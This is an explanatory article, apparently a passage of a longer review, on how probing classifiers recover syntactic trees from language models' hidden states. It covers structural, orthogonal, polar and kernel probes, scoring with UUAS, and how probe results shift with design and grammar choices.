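# Probing Language Models for Syntactic Structure: How Probes Are Designed and How Stable Their Results Are

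## What is a probing classifier, and what does it mean to probe for syntax?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict some property of a text from the internal states of a larger model. The larger model is usually a language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The property is usually linguistic, such as whether a word is a noun or which noun is the subject of a verb. If the probe predicts the property well on sentences it was not trained on, the internal states carry information about that property.

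People build probes because neural networks are opaque. Engineers of older language software picked its features by hand, as Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) recall in *Schrödinger's Tree*, so they knew what it relied on. A neural network develops its own features during training, as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the first probes of language systems to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the classifiers could predict.

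Syntax, the way words combine into phrases and sentences, is an attractive target for probing because a language model's ordinary training text contains no sentence diagrams. Any grammatical structure in the model's internal states therefore arose from strings of words alone.

### Inside the language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

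In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which have 32 each. Mistral-7B produces 192 hidden states for a six-word sentence, six at each layer, if each word is one token. When a model split a word into several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' vectors so that each word had one vector per layer.

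Because of this mixing, the same word has different hidden states in different sentences. In Mistral and Llama, a word's hidden state depends only on that word and the ones before it, while in BERT it also depends on the words after it. Hidden states also differ between layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer-based language models. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to recover, the most common answer was the middle layers.

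A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Mistral-7B has about seven billion of them. Researchers freeze the weights, which means keeping them fixed while the probe is trained. Otherwise the language model could itself learn the property from the probe's examples, and a good score would be little evidence of what the model had learned before then.

### Training a probe for parts of speech

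Part of speech makes a simple first example. The Universal Dependencies project, an open effort to annotate many languages under one scheme, distinguishes 17 parts of speech, among them noun, verb, adjective and determiner (words like "the"). To build a probe for them, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Collect sentences in which someone has already labelled every word.
2. Run the frozen language model over the sentences and store each word's hidden state at one chosen layer.
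3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that it did not meet in training.

The classifier can be very simple. A linear probe takes a hidden state *h* and computes *Wh + b*, where *W* is a table of numbers and *b* a short list of offsets. This gives one score for each part of speech, and the probe predicts the one with the highest score. With hidden states of 1,000 numbers and 17 labels, the probe has 17,017 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a language model's seven billion. Training starts from random values and gradually adjusts them so that the correct label's score rises and the others fall.

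The sentences used in step 3 are the training set, and those used in step 4 are the test set. Many studies also keep a validation set to make decisions such as when to stop training. Diego-Simón and colleagues used English web text divided into these three sets for their syntactic probes. They discarded sentences with web or e-mail addresses and a few that could not be aligned with the models' tokens, which left 11,827 sentences for training, 1,851 for validation and 1,869 for testing.

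Training a probe involves randomness in the probe's starting values, the order of the training examples, and sometimes the split of the data into sets. A computer generates its random numbers from a chosen starting number, called the random seed. Reusing a seed should reproduce the same probe, and changing it gives a slightly different one. The language model and the question stay the same, so a finding that appears under one seed and vanishes under another is weak evidence. Stability, in this sense, is how little a result changes when something that should not matter, such as the seed, changes.

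If the probe labels 95% of the test words correctly, how much that reveals about the language model depends on how accurately the words could be labeled without it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, a chapter of their textbook, report that giving every English word its most frequent tag already yields about 92% accuracy. The best systems and people both reach about 97%, only five points higher. Careful studies need other comparisons besides a simple baseline, and many also run control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

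### Sentences as trees

Part of speech is a property of single words, but most of syntax concerns relations between words. Probing studies usually represent these relations as a dependency tree. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the tree through pairs of words, each consisting of a head, which is the organising word, and a dependent, which modifies the head or fills a role such as its subject or object. One word, the root, has no head. Every other word has exactly one head and can be reached by a path from the root.

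Take "The mouse by the cat moves", a sentence on a pattern that Diego-Simón and colleagues use to test probes. The root is "moves". The other five words each have a head, which makes five links:

- the – mouse
- mouse – moves
- cat – mouse
- by – cat
- the – cat

The mouse is what moves, so "mouse" depends on "moves". The cat only helps to say which mouse, so "cat" depends on "mouse", and "by" and the second "the" attach to "cat". (Some grammarians would make "by" the head of "cat". The tree here follows the Universal Dependencies scheme.)

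A treebank is a collection of sentences with trees like this. Annotators either draw the trees themselves or correct a program's output. The May 2026 release of Universal Dependencies (2026) contains about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words. The previous release had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. The treebank provides the labels for training a probe and the correct answers for testing it.

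Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words in the tree. Linear distance is how many positions apart they are in the sentence, so neighbours have a linear distance of one.

| Words | Tree distance | Linear distance |
|---|---|---|
| mouse, moves | 1 | 4 |
| cat, moves | 2 | 1 |
| by, moves | 3 | 3 |
| first "the", moves | 2 | 5 |

The top two rows show why this sentence was chosen. The subject is one link from its verb but four positions away, while "cat" is right beside the verb and has no direct link to it. A noun that is near the verb but isn't its subject is called an attractor, and a reader or a program can mistake it for the subject. In ordinary text the two distances agree much more often, since many links join neighbours, so a probe that had learned only to connect nearby words would still get many links right. Detecting such a probe requires sentences like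 this one.

Probing for whole trees became popular after *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe, a linear map that turns hidden states into estimates of tree distance. A standard algorithm can build a predicted tree from these estimates, which researchers then have to score.

### Scoring a predicted tree

The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the fraction of true links that the predicted tree contains. "Undirected" means that the score ignores which word of a pair is the head, and "unlabelled" means that it ignores the kind of relation, such as subject or object. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) excludes punctuation and the marker that singles out the root from the count.

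Here are three possible predictions for the running example.

| Predicted tree | True links found | UUAS |
|---|---|---|
| The correct tree | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "cat" linked to "moves" in place of "mouse", all else correct | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Each word linked to the next | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

The tree in the middle row scores as high as 0.8 even though it has the wrong subject, and finding the subject is arguably the only hard part of this sentence. The chain of neighbours gets two links right, both between "the" and the noun that follows it, which takes no grasp of the sentence as a whole. UUAS weights all links equally, and published figures usually pool a whole test set, so a probe can score high while regularly failing on one important kind of link.

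A more targeted test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. Often one is grammatical and the other is not, as in "The mouse by the cats moves" and "The mouse by the cats move". Matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cats", would favour the wrong sentence. Researchers most often use minimal pairs without a probe, to measure the model's behaviour rather than its hidden states. They check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Agarwal and colleagues did this with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs.

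Minimal pairs can also serve as training data for a probe. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, averages the hidden states over each sentence and trains a linear probe to predict which side of its pair the sentence came from. Random guessing would be right half the time.

### Lexical, associative and structural properties

Identifying a word's part of speech requires different things of a probe than linking a subject to its verb. We need to explain that difference before we can claim that syntactic probes are less stable than others.

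A property is lexical if the identity of a single word largely determines it, as with a word's usual part of speech. It is associative if it depends largely on a word's connotations or the words it usually appears with. Sentiment is the standard example, and Reblitz-Richardson's pairs include "excellent food" and "terrible food". A property is structural if it depends on how the words connect. Kulmizev and Nivre give the classic sentence "she saw the man with the telescope", in which either she or the man may have the telescope. Both readings have the same words in the same order but different syntax trees, so a list of the words can't distinguish them.

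These boundaries are blurred. Part of speech, for example, is not purely lexical. In two large English collections that Jurafsky and Martin describe, about 85% of distinct words have only one possible tag, but the rest include so many common words that more than half of the words in running text are ambiguous. "Back" can be an adjective, a noun, a verb, an adverb or a particle (as in "buy back"), and only the context shows which it is.

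Tree links are not purely structural. "The" nearly always attaches to a noun shortly after it, as in two of the five links in the running example.

Test sets have the same problem. One of Reblitz-Richardson's syntactic pairs contrasts "She handed the finished report" with "She handed finished the report". Word counts can't separate the two because the words are the same, but a classifier could identify the bad sentence from the odd sequence "handed finished", without using a syntax tree. Another set, which was meant to require combining several words, contrasts lying to one's parents to "protect" a brother with lying to "humiliate" him. A classifier that used only word counts, with no language model, still reached 63% on it, where chance is 50%. It seems best to treat the three categories as matters of degree and to check how well a classifier can do on each test using words alone.

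### Three claims that a probe result may support

Suppose now that a probe finds the link between "mouse" and "moves". Belinkov notes that the literature has described such successes in terms of quality, readability or usability, often without defining them. Three different claims tend to hide behind these words:

- *The information can be recovered.* Given hidden states from new sentences, a probe can tell that "mouse" and "moves" belong together. Accuracy on a test set supports this, provided it beats what one could achieve without the language model's help.
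- *The model represents the information as structure.* The hidden states encode the link itself, and the probe is not piecing it together from cues that tend to accompany links, such as nearness or the fact that mice often move. Supporting this takes sentences in which the cues and the tree disagree, and some check on what the probe learned from its own training labels.
- *The model uses the information.* When the model predicts "moves" and not "move", the link to "mouse" plays a part in that prediction. Here the researcher has to intervene, by altering the hidden states and observing whether the output changes.

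Each claim is stronger than the one above it and has less published evidence to support it. Graichen and colleagues coded the outcomes of 147 studies with probes, and 85% of those studies reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers acknowledge that publication bias may account for some of that success, but there is little doubt that probes can recover syntactic information. Only 19% of the studies in their database intervened on a model. A hidden state can contain information as a by-product of some other computation, and a probe trained on frozen states cannot show whether later layers use it.

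A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a low score alone does not show why the probe failed. The hidden states may lack the information, they may hold it in a form that a linear map cannot extract, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it.

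## How does a structural probe recover a sentence's tree?

The only part of the structural probe that needs training is a linear map, which is the same for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning trained it to make the distances between a sentence's word vectors match the distances between the words in its syntax tree.

### The table of distances

These are the true tree distances for "The mouse by the cat moves", with the two occurrences of "the" numbered.

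| | the₁ | mouse | by | the₂ | cat | moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the₁** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **mouse** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **by** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **the₂** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **cat** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **moves** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The pairs at distance 1 are the five links of the tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that such a table and an undirected tree always determine each other, so the table omits only the direction and type of each link.

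Predicting all 15 distances is harder than finding the five links, because the probe must also get the longer distances right, such as the three links between "by" and "moves". Hewitt and Manning wanted this stricter test because they were asking whether the arrangement of the vectors contains the whole tree.

### From hidden states to distances

Hewitt and Manning, too, averaged the vectors of any word that the model had split into several tokens, so they regarded their BERT scores as a lower bound.

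The linear map is a table of numbers, *B*, which turns each hidden state *h* into a new and usually shorter vector *Bh*. The predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is the squared length of the difference between their mapped vectors:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

Hidden states hold much besides syntax, so the map *B* has to suppress what is irrelevant to the tree. Suppose that hidden states had only three numbers, with (1.0, 0.2, 5.0) for "mouse" and (0.2, 0.8, −3.0) for "moves". The difference is (0.8, −0.6, 8.0), and its squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 + 64 = 65. The words are only one link apart in the tree, but the third number, which might have to do with meaning, contributes 64 of the 65. A map that drops the third number leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose squared length is 1, the same as the distance in the tree. A real *B* suppresses irrelevant information by forming weighted sums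 of hundreds of numbers.

### Training the map

Training adjusts *B* to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a sentence of *n* words with true tree distances *t*(*i*, *j*), the loss is

(1/*n*²) Σ |*t*(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *j*)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of words and counts each pair in both orders. A 40-word sentence has 1,600 ordered pairs and the running example has 36. Dividing by *n*² gives every sentence an equal say, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues explain.

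Hewitt and Manning trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. They processed 20 sentences at a time and made up to 40 passes through the data. Whenever the validation loss failed to reach a new low, they cut the learning rate to a tenth. Researchers still use nearly the same method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, uses the same averaging, squared distance and absolute error.

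Suppose a trained probe predicts the following squared distances for the running example. The numbers are invented, but six points that satisfy them exactly do exist.

| | the₁ | mouse | by | the₂ | cat | moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the₁** | 0 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| **mouse** | 0.8 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| **by** | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| **the₂** | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
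| **cat** | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **moves** | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0 |

The errors on the 15 pairs add up to 4.7. Counting each pair twice and dividing by 36 gives a loss of about 0.26, so a typical prediction is off by roughly a quarter of a link.

### From distances to a tree

None of the predictions is exactly 1, so the links can no longer be read off the table. The probe's tree is instead the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words without loops and has the smallest total distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues find it with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from nearest to farthest and links each pair unless a path already connects it:

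1. the₂ – cat (0.7): link.
2. the₁ – mouse (0.8): link.
3. by – cat (1.1): link.
4. mouse – moves (1.2): link.
5. by – the₂ (1.3): skip, because a path through "cat" already connects them.
6. mouse – cat (1.4): link. All six words are now connected.

These are the five true links, so the UUAS is 1.0.

If the distance between "cat" and "moves" drops from 1.5 to 1.3 and the other distances stay the same, the algorithm reaches this pair before "mouse" and "cat", and links it. When it gets to "mouse" and "cat", a path through "moves" already connects them, so it doesn't link them. "By the cat" now attaches to the verb, as if it described where the moving happens. The UUAS drops to 0.8, though the loss rises only from 0.26 to 0.27.

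"Mouse", "cat" and "moves" form a triangle here, and the tree keeps the two shorter sides. If the side between "mouse" and "moves" had been the longest, the tree would have left out the link between the verb and its subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that real probes tend to link the verb to both nouns in sentences of this pattern. They connect this error with a bias towards nearby words.

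An error's effect on the order of the distances matters more than its size. The probe puts "by" and the second "the" 0.7 too close together without changing the tree, but an error of the same size between "cat" and "moves" makes the tree miss a correct link. Doubling every predicted distance would make the loss much worse but leave the tree unchanged. Two probes trained from different seeds could therefore reach almost the same loss and still disagree about a link, if the predicted distances among some three words are nearly equal.

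### Direction and type

The distance between "mouse" and "moves" is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which word is the head. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for this, with its own map *B*. It predicts a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root, from the squared length of its mapped vector, ‖*Bh*‖². The loss is again the absolute error, but divided by *n* because there is one prediction per word.

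In the running example, "moves" has depth 0, "mouse" has depth 1, the first "the" and "cat" have depth 2, and "by" and the second "the" have depth 3. The shallower word in each link is the head.

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) combines the depth and distance probes to build directed trees. The method takes the shallowest word as the root and allows links only from a shallower word to a deeper one. Of the remaining trees, it chooses the one with the smallest total distance.

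Mistakes about depth can then change which words are linked. If the depth probe placed "cat" slightly above "mouse", "mouse" could no longer be the head of "cat". The only word above "cat" would be "moves", so "by the cat" would be attached to the verb, even though the distances were accurate enough to attach it correctly.

Neither probe identifies the type of a link. In "The cat chases the mouse", both nouns are one link from the verb and have depth 1, so the true distances and depths don't distinguish the subject from the object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced a later probe that also captures the type and direction of links.

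Hewitt and Manning saw some advantage in leaving out direction, because grammarians disagree about matters such as whether a preposition is the head of its noun. But this removes only part of the disagreement, because grammatical schemes also differ in which words they link. In the surface-syntactic scheme that Kulmizev and colleagues compare with Universal Dependencies, "by" comes between "mouse" and "cat" in the tree. The two nouns are therefore two links apart, and a probe that joins them directly is wrong by that scheme.

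### Why squared distances?

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, but they left open the question of why. Taking square roots afterwards would not change the order of the distances, so the recovered tree would be the same. Squaring matters during training, when the probe has to match the actual distances in the parse tree.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offer a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. In the tree, "cat" is linked to "mouse", "by" and the second "the". Each of these three words is at distance 1 from "cat" and at distance 2 from the other two. With ordinary distances, "cat" would have to be the midpoint between "mouse" and "by", and also the midpoint between "mouse" and "the". "By" and "the" would then occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The same problem arises in any tree that branches.

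Squared distances solve this problem. Suppose "cat" is at one corner of a cube with edges of length 1, and its three neighbours are at the other ends of the edges that meet there. Each neighbour is at distance 1 from "cat", and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between any two neighbours is 1 + 1 = 2. An explainer by Google PAIR, a Google research group, calls this a Pythagorean embedding.

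The construction works for every tree. Place the root at zero and give each link a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. Every word then sits one step from its head. For the running example this takes five dimensions:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| moves | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| mouse | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| the₁ | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| by | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
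| the₂ | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |

The positions of "by" and "moves" differ in three places, so their squared distance is 3, the same as their tree distance. A word's depth is the number of ones in its position, so in this ideal arrangement one map would give both distance and depth. Coenen and colleagues also prove that for every power below 2, some trees cannot fit. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) had already applied the squared-distance relation to evolutionary trees.

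A language model would not need to reserve a direction for every link in every sentence. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, randomly chosen directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so placing each word a random step away from its head gives almost the same result.

Squared distances can therefore fit trees, but whether a language model arranges its words this way is an empirical question. Coenen and colleagues found only an approximate fit in BERT-large. After they applied Hewitt and Manning's map, the average squared distance between linked words ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas an exact fit would give 1 for every relation. Prepositions were also unexpectedly close to the words they relate to.

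### Why a linear map, and how large?

Hewitt and Manning kept the map linear to test the narrow hypothesis that tree distances are already present in the geometry of the hidden states. They thought a deep neural network would almost certainly recover more links than their probe. But a more powerful probe could succeed by computing the tree itself, even if the geometry didn't encode those distances. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) object in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* that there is no prior reason to expect a model to store syntax linearly.

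A linear map can have many adjustable numbers. Each hidden state in BERT-large has 1,024 numbers, so a square *B* for it has 1,024 × 1,024 entries. That is over a million, about 60 times as many as in the part-of-speech probe described earlier.

Researchers can shrink the map by giving *B* fewer rows. The number of rows sets the length of the mapped vectors and limits the rank of *B*, which is the number of independent dimensions the mapping keeps. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the part of the space that *B* picks out the "syntactic subspace". When Hewitt and Manning varied the number of rows, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128. At 64 rows, the map for BERT-large has 65,536 entries.

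They found it curious that all three of their models needed about the same rank. Sentence length may be part of the reason. An exact fit for a tree of *n* words takes *n* − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words, and few sentences are longer. This is a guess, since the probe's fits are not exact.

The individual entries of *B* have no meaning on their own, because rotating all the mapped vectors together changes every entry without changing any distance. Two training runs can therefore produce very different versions of *B* but identical trees. Comparing the distances or the trees is a better test of a probe's stability than comparing the entries.

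### The original results

Hewitt and Manning applied the probes to BERT-base, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, to BERT-large, and to ELMo, an older language model that reads text with recurrent networks. They also needed baselines, to see how well the method does without a trained model's knowledge of context:

- *Chain* links each word to the next and uses no vectors.
- *ELMo layer 0* gives each word a vector that ignores the rest of the sentence.
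- *Decay* averages those vectors over the sentence and halves a word's weight with each step of linear distance.
- *Random layer* passes them through a recurrent layer of ELMo's size with random, untrained weights.

In their results below, UUAS is a percentage. The distance correlation measures how well the predicted distances rank word pairs in the same order as the true distances, with 1 for a perfect match. The last column is the share of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

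| Source of vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Decay | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Random layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% |

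The most informative comparison is between ELMo layer 1 and the random layer. Both can mix information between words, but only ELMo's layer was trained on text, and it scores 17 points higher. The random layer's trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. The table has no untrained version of BERT, so it doesn't show how much of BERT's score comes from training.

ELMo layer 0 does much worse than the chain, and the running example suggests one reason. Layer 0 doesn't use context, so the two occurrences of "the" have the same vector, and the distance between them is zero whatever *B* is. The spanning tree therefore links them first, though they aren't linked in the correct tree.

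Yet the depth probe identifies the root in 54.3% of sentences from the same context-free vectors, presumably because the main verb is often recognisable from the word alone. Depth, unlike distance, therefore seems to be partly a lexical property, so a good score from the depth probe is weaker evidence of structure than one from the distance probe.

BERT-large's score of 82.5 means that more than one link in six is still wrong. Hewitt and Manning's companion blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows some of the errors in the predicted trees for four sentences with a growing number of attractors between subject and verb. The subject stayed close to its verb in all four, but the trees also attached "the" to a verb, which a proper parser would never do.

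## How do the choice of probe, score and grammar change the answer?

Hewitt and Manning's results depend on the language model, the linear map, the loss used in training, the score, and the grammar behind the treebank. Researchers have since varied each of the other four while keeping the language model fixed. Some changes hardly matter, but others shift the score by more than ten points or reverse a ranking.

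### Separating rotation from scaling

Any linear map *B* amounts to a rotation, a stretching or shrinking along each axis, and a second rotation. The second rotation has no effect on distances, so Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, left it out. Their orthogonal probe computes

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*s* ⊙ *V*ᵀ(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

where *V* is the rotation, *s* is a list with one scaling number per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A penalty during training keeps *V* close to a true rotation.

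This probe can produce the same distances as a full-sized structural probe, and on BERT-large the two reached nearly the same UUAS, 82.5 and 82.3. Its advantage is that several tasks can share one rotation while each has its own scaling numbers. If a task's scaling number for a dimension shrinks to zero, the probe can do that task without that dimension.

Limisiewicz and Mareček used this to compare tree distance with linear distance and with distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. At layer 16, tree distance used 126 of the 1,024 dimensions and WordNet distance used 131, with none in common. This suggests that BERT-large keeps the two kinds of information separate, though Limisiewicz and Mareček warn that other annotations might overlap. Tree distance and linear distance shared 23 dimensions, presumably because a word's position often indicates which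 words it is linked to.

The orthogonal probe's loss is not convex, so training could get stuck in different solutions from different starting values. In practice, the correlation for tree distance varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over six runs.

### Reading the direction and type of a link

A head-word probe does without distances. For each word, it scores every other word, and an artificial root, as a possible head. A simple version has one map for dependents, *P*, and one for heads, *Q*:

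score(*i*, *j*) = (*Phᵢ*) · (*Qhⱼ*)

The probability that word *j* is the head of word *i* is then exp(score(*i*, *j*)) divided by the sum of exp(score(*i*, *k*)) over all candidate heads *k*. Training raises the probability of the true head. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the candidates for the head of "mouse" are the other five words and the root, and the true head is "moves".

Because *P* and *Q* differ, swapping two words changes their score, so this probe also gives the direction of a link. It assumes less about geometry than the structural probe does, since it can find every head even if the distances between hidden states are wrong for words two or three links apart. High accuracy therefore shows that heads can be recovered, but not that the vectors are arranged like a tree. Picking heads one at a time can produce loops, such as "cat" and "mouse" each being the other's head, which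 a directed spanning-tree algorithm prevents.

The polar probe keeps the structural probe's distances and adds direction and type. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, an earlier paper by Diego-Simón and colleagues, the vector between two linked words, *v* = *B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*), has two uses. Its squared length is the predicted distance, as before, and the way it points shows the type of link. Training adds a second loss, which is the average over pairs of links of

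(cos(*v*, *v*′) − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 if they don't. The cosine is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, so subject links should all end up parallel, and at right angles to object links. The researchers gave this loss ten times the weight of the structural one. To classify a new link, they compare it with the average vector of each type. Swapping the two words reverses the vector, so the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

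The two losses can't both reach zero. The running example has two determiner links, from "the" to "mouse" and from "the" to "cat". If these links are parallel and equally long, the two occurrences of "the" are as far apart as "mouse" and "cat", which is one link, but their distance in the tree is three. An exact fit to the tree would need the two determiner links to be at right angles.

This conflict seems to do little harm, since the polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's. At layer 16, the polar probe found the correct head and type for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 60.6% in Mistral-7B and 62.9% in Llama-2-7B.

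The researchers also measured how often two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The figure was 95% for the polar probe, 80% for raw hidden states and 74% for the structural probe. Training the structural probe on distances alone therefore removed some of the hidden states' information about link type, so someone who looked for link types only in that probe's output would underestimate how well the model represents them.

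### A probe against a parser

Hall Maudslay and colleagues asked whether a probe for syntax needs a special design. They compared the structural probe with a simple parser, a program that predicts syntax trees. The two used the same linear map and distance formula but different losses.

The structural probe's loss counts the error on every pair of words. The parser's loss, from a method called the structured perceptron, compares two totals:

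(sum of *d* over the links of the true tree) − (sum of *d* over the links of the minimum spanning tree)

This loss is zero whenever the minimum spanning tree is the true tree, however wrong the other distances are. The invented distances in the previous section gave the correct tree, so the parser's loss is 0, while the structural probe's is 0.26. In the version with "cat" too close to "moves", a wrong link of length 1.3 replaces a true one of length 1.4, which raises the parser's loss by 0.1 but the structural probe's by only 0.01.

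Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both on the final layer of multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, with at most 12,000 sentences each. For each language, they tuned the rank of the map, the learning rate and the amount of dropout, which is used to reduce overfitting.

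The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, and in English it led by 11.1 points. On distance correlation, Hewitt and Manning's other score, the structural probe scored higher in all nine languages. The parser did especially badly in Japanese and Arabic, perhaps because those treebanks have longer sentences.

### Why the two scores disagree

UUAS depends only on which word pairs end up in the spanning tree, while distance correlation depends on how all pairs rank by distance. Most pairs are not links. The running example has five links among its 15 pairs, and a 40-word sentence has 39 among 780.

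Two sets of predictions for the running example show how the ranking can flip. The first puts linked words at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance 2. The second is the set from the previous section that puts "cat" too close to "moves".

| Predicted distances | UUAS | Distance correlation | Correlation after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links 1, all other pairs 2 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| "cat" too close to "moves" | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

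The first set gives a perfect tree but doesn't distinguish a distance of two links from one of three. The second has a wrong link but puts the long distances in roughly the right order, so its correlation is higher.

The last column gives the correlation between the true distances and the distances in the predicted tree, counted as the number of links between each pair of words. Using the tree's distances fully corrects the first set but makes the second worse, because one wrong link changes the distance for many pairs. In the predicted tree, "by the cat" attaches to the verb, which puts "by" four links from the first "the" and two from "moves".

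When Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied the same rebuilding step to their real predictions, the structural probe's lead disappeared, and the parser was ahead by 0.0006 on average. Much of the parser's apparent weakness therefore came from learning only which words were near and which were far, which is all its loss requires.

They tentatively recommend UUAS, which is older and better understood. One of their reviewers objected that a parser trained to output trees can't show whether the hidden states already contained trees. They replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only converted into tables of distances. That seems right, but the better score still depends on the question. UUAS suits the question of whether a simple map can recover the links. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was about the whole layout of the vectors, and a map that only separates near from far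 would be poor evidence for it.

A single UUAS for all links also hides differences between grammatical relations, so *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports UUAS separately for each of 42 relations. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) suggests that a better score would also account for how strongly a probe predicts each link and for the probe's false positives.

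### Does syntax need a non-linear probe?

White and colleagues wanted to allow non-linear transformations without adding adjustable numbers. They used kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if they had first been mapped into another space. With their most successful kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), the squared distance becomes

2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖² / 2σ²)

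where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The map *B* has the same size as before.

White and colleagues compared the RBF and linear probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT in six languages. The RBF probe had a higher UUAS in all six, scoring 62.8 against 58.0 in English and 57.0 against 48.5 in Tamil. They conclude that BERT encodes at least some of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, and note that the RBF formula resembles the one BERT uses to compute how much each word draws on the others.

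The conclusion doesn't follow from these scores. The RBF distance increases whenever the ordinary squared distance does, so with the same *B* both rank word pairs in the same order, and the spanning tree depends only on that order. A linear probe with the *B* that the RBF probe learned would therefore produce the same trees and the same UUAS of 62.8, but the usual training didn't find that linear map.

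The kernel changes the loss. An RBF squared distance cannot exceed 2, so the probe can't match the long distances in a tree. White and colleagues note that training therefore concentrates on nearby pairs. The RBF probe's distance correlation was the best of the four kernels in only two languages, and in English it fell from 0.738 to 0.721. This is much like the parser's result, probably for the same reason.

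A polynomial kernel can change the order of the distances, so it is a fairer test of non-linear encoding. It improved UUAS in English and Tamil but lowered it in the other four languages.

### Two ways to draw the same tree

Every score so far measures agreement with a treebank, and treebanks follow different grammars. In the running example, Universal Dependencies (UD) links "cat" directly to "mouse", while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) links both words to "by". The two trees share four of their five links, so a probe that recovered the UD tree perfectly would have a UUAS of 0.8 on the SUD tree.

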